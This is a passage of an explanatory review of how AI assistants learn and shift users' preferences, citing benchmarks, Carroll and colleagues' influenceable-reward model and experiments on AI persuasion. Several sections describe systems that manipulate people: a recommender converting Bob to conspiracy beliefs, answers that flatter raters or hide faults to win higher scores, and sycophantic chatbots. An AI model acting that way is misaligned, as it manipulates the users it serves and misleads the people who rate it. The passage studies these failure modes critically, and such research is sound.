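The more basic limit is that a language model generated the change in preference that followed each event. When three people read the conversation about the event and were told the old preference, most of them picked the intended new one in 52 of 60 cases. Readers can therefore usually infer the intended change, but this isn't evidence that real people change in the same way, for example that chief executives lose their taste for Socratic discussion. In the human data, more than four in five events were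 not followed by a large shift, yet 59% of the test questions concern a changed preference. An assistant that did well on the test by assuming change after every event would often be wrong about real people, and would do better to ask whether an event such as a new job had changed the user's preferences.

Preferences can also change more than once, or change back. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests longer chains of changes and finds that a log of what changed and why improves agents' results by an average of 1.5%.

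### Learning from someone who is still learning

Someone who is still learning what they like makes choices that don't yet reflect their tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such choices. In one example, a film recommender's user tries many genres before settling on thrillers. The user's tastes are fixed, and the recommender sees what the user watches but not how much they enjoy it.

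The answer depends on how the user learns. One possible assumption is that the user has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss per film, compared with always picking the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The recommender can then do nearly as well as the user by assuming that the genre of the last film is the user's favourite. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the recommender's total loss is at most 1 more than the user's.

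But this assumption isn't enough to learn how the user feels about the other genres. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether the other genres are worthless to them or just as good as thrillers. Observing more of these choices won't help, so an assistant could suggest a film tonight but would have no basis for choosing one if there were no thrillers left.

The other assumption is that the user follows the softmax rule, using their current guesses about how good each genre is, and that these guesses approach the truth. The less popular choices are then informative. A simple method is to count how often the user has picked each option and convert the shares into rewards with the softmax formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the method's average error shrinks towards zero if the user learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option.

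Suppose thrillers are worth 1.39 more than comedies to a user with β = 1, but the user starts out thinking they are equally good. The user watches five of each in the first ten films, then chooses thrillers four times out of five. After 20 films the count is 13 to 7, which implies a difference of ln(13/7) = 0.62, less than half the true value. After 120 films it is 93 to 27, which implies 1.24. The early experiments distort the estimate less as the user watches more films. If preferences drift, however, even a record that is accurate today will go out of date.

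Real people may not learn as well as either assumption requires. If the traveller has one noisy night in an excellent hotel and never returns, her guess about it stays wrong. An observer would conclude that she dislikes it, and her later bookings elsewhere would seem to confirm this. The method also requires the observer to know β.

### When the system changes the person

An assistant that makes recommendations for months can also change the traveller's preferences. Suppose she at first takes a quiet hotel on 60% of nights, so the best forecast is right 60% of the time. Her assistant keeps recommending central hotels, she gets used to the bustle, and eventually she takes a central hotel on 95% of nights. The best forecast is now right 95% of the time. Prediction has improved because her choices vary less, though the assistant has learned nothing about what she wanted at the start.

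The hurried traveller took whatever was at the top of the list, so her choices misrepresented her tastes, but her tastes stayed the same. In this case, the new choices may reflect the person's tastes accurately, and the problem is where those tastes came from.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what follows for a system that is supposed to give people what they want. They extend the Markov decision process with a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges things at the moment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action by the system can change both the outside world and the person:

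P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The system influences the person if it changes how likely the possible paths of θ are, compared with doing nothing. By this definition, influence can be good or bad. A teacher influences a pupil, for example, and a therapist has to influence a client to be of any help.

In an ordinary decision process, the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. When preferences can change, different versions of the same person may disagree about which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order her a burger. The assistant could also learn that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. If it acted on this, she would end up truly content, but the Alice who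 gave the original instruction would be horrified.

### Which preferences should count?

In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate each showing at −100. But a single showing turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Let each step without conspiracy theories be worth 0 to the original Bob, and consider three steps:

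| Whose preferences count | Three showings | No showings |
|---|---|---|
| Present: Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Initial: Bob as he is at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Final: Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

A system that counts Bob's present preferences at each step does best by converting him when there are three or more steps. This objective sounds reasonable, since the person at each moment is the one who lives through it, and recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period come close to it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the system can give the changed person a higher average reward in the long run, and it plans far enough ahead, it will always bring about the change.

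Using final preferences is worse still. People often understand their own wants better in hindsight, which is the argument for judging everything by the preferences they end up with. But then nothing stops the system from shaping those preferences. Even one showing makes converting Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in the usual way of training language models on human ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters them or hides its faults can earn a better score.

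Optimizing for Bob's initial preferences protects him in the table, but it wouldn't if he were already a believer when he started using the system. The system would then keep him one, and if he lost interest, it would try to revive it. This objective can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it, and an assistant that serves his initial preferences would keep encouraging him to write.

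That leaves reflective preferences, or what the person would want after ideal reflection. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody reaches such a state, so nobody can observe these preferences, and someone has to decide what counts as better thinking. Derek is a counterexample here too. He may already know that poetry won't make him happy and still want to be a poet on reflection. If the assistant served this wish, it would change him so that he no longer had it.

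Carroll and colleagues examine four more answers, which try to limit influence in other ways:

- The system could use the preferences that the person would have developed without it. It would then give up on helping anyone to change for the better, and it would still push Derek into poetry.
- It could serve present preferences but avoid all influence. In most of their examples, the only way to do this is to do nothing.
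- It could ignore everything beyond the next step. But a recommender that did so would always choose clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust tomorrow.
- It could act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. For Bob, this again means doing nothing.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to show that each objective can fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often real systems would fail. They also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems harmless. For example, a child might hate the first piano lesson, love all the later ones, and lose interest if the lessons stopped. Most people would call the lessons' influence good, so the rewards and probabilities alone can't determine whether influence is acceptable.

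More data about the person wouldn't settle this either, because the examples assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Someone would still have to decide which changes are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that success at satisfying the preferences people express doesn't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

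### How much assistants change people in experiments

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

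This gap of 25 points looks like a large effect of talking to an AI. But the sizes of the groups in the study imply what people had chosen beforehand:

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 45.5% |

So the AI conversation hardly changed the overall share, and most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then became keener on human company. The two questions had slightly different wording, so the comparison over time is approximate.

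The AI did change what people thought of it. They rated its emotional support 0.91 standard deviations higher after the conversation than they had expected to, and those who had originally wanted a human ended up rating it as highly as the others had rated it beforehand. This looks more like people learning about an unfamiliar option than acquiring a new taste.

Shi and colleagues also ran a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is better evidence of a lasting effect, because the researchers didn't ask people to choose straight after one good conversation.

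Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether an assistant has more influence when it knows its user. They had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model had either a summary of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a survey, or no personal information. People's views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did have some effect on how they shared information and sought advice. The researchers planned the study to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones, and five days is short compared with the months that a travel assistant would have.

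Earlier results are also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats had no effect on how appealing people found a chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that tailoring arguments to the person had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages ChatGPT matched to people's personality or politics were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

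How an assistant behaves may matter more than how much it knows about its user. In a three-week experiment, people who used a sycophantic chatbot, one that readily agrees with its user, came to find human company more effortful and less satisfying (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Recommenders can also affect attitudes quickly. Twitter's engagement-based feed, for example, made people feel slightly worse about their political opponents.

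All these experiments measure influence by comparing groups of people. The definition by Carroll and colleagues requires a similar comparison, between a person with the system and the same person without it. An assistant with one user can't observe both. It could keep a dated note of what the traveller said she wanted in January and show it to her in December, so she can decide whether she is glad she changed. But by then the assistant may have influenced that judgement too.
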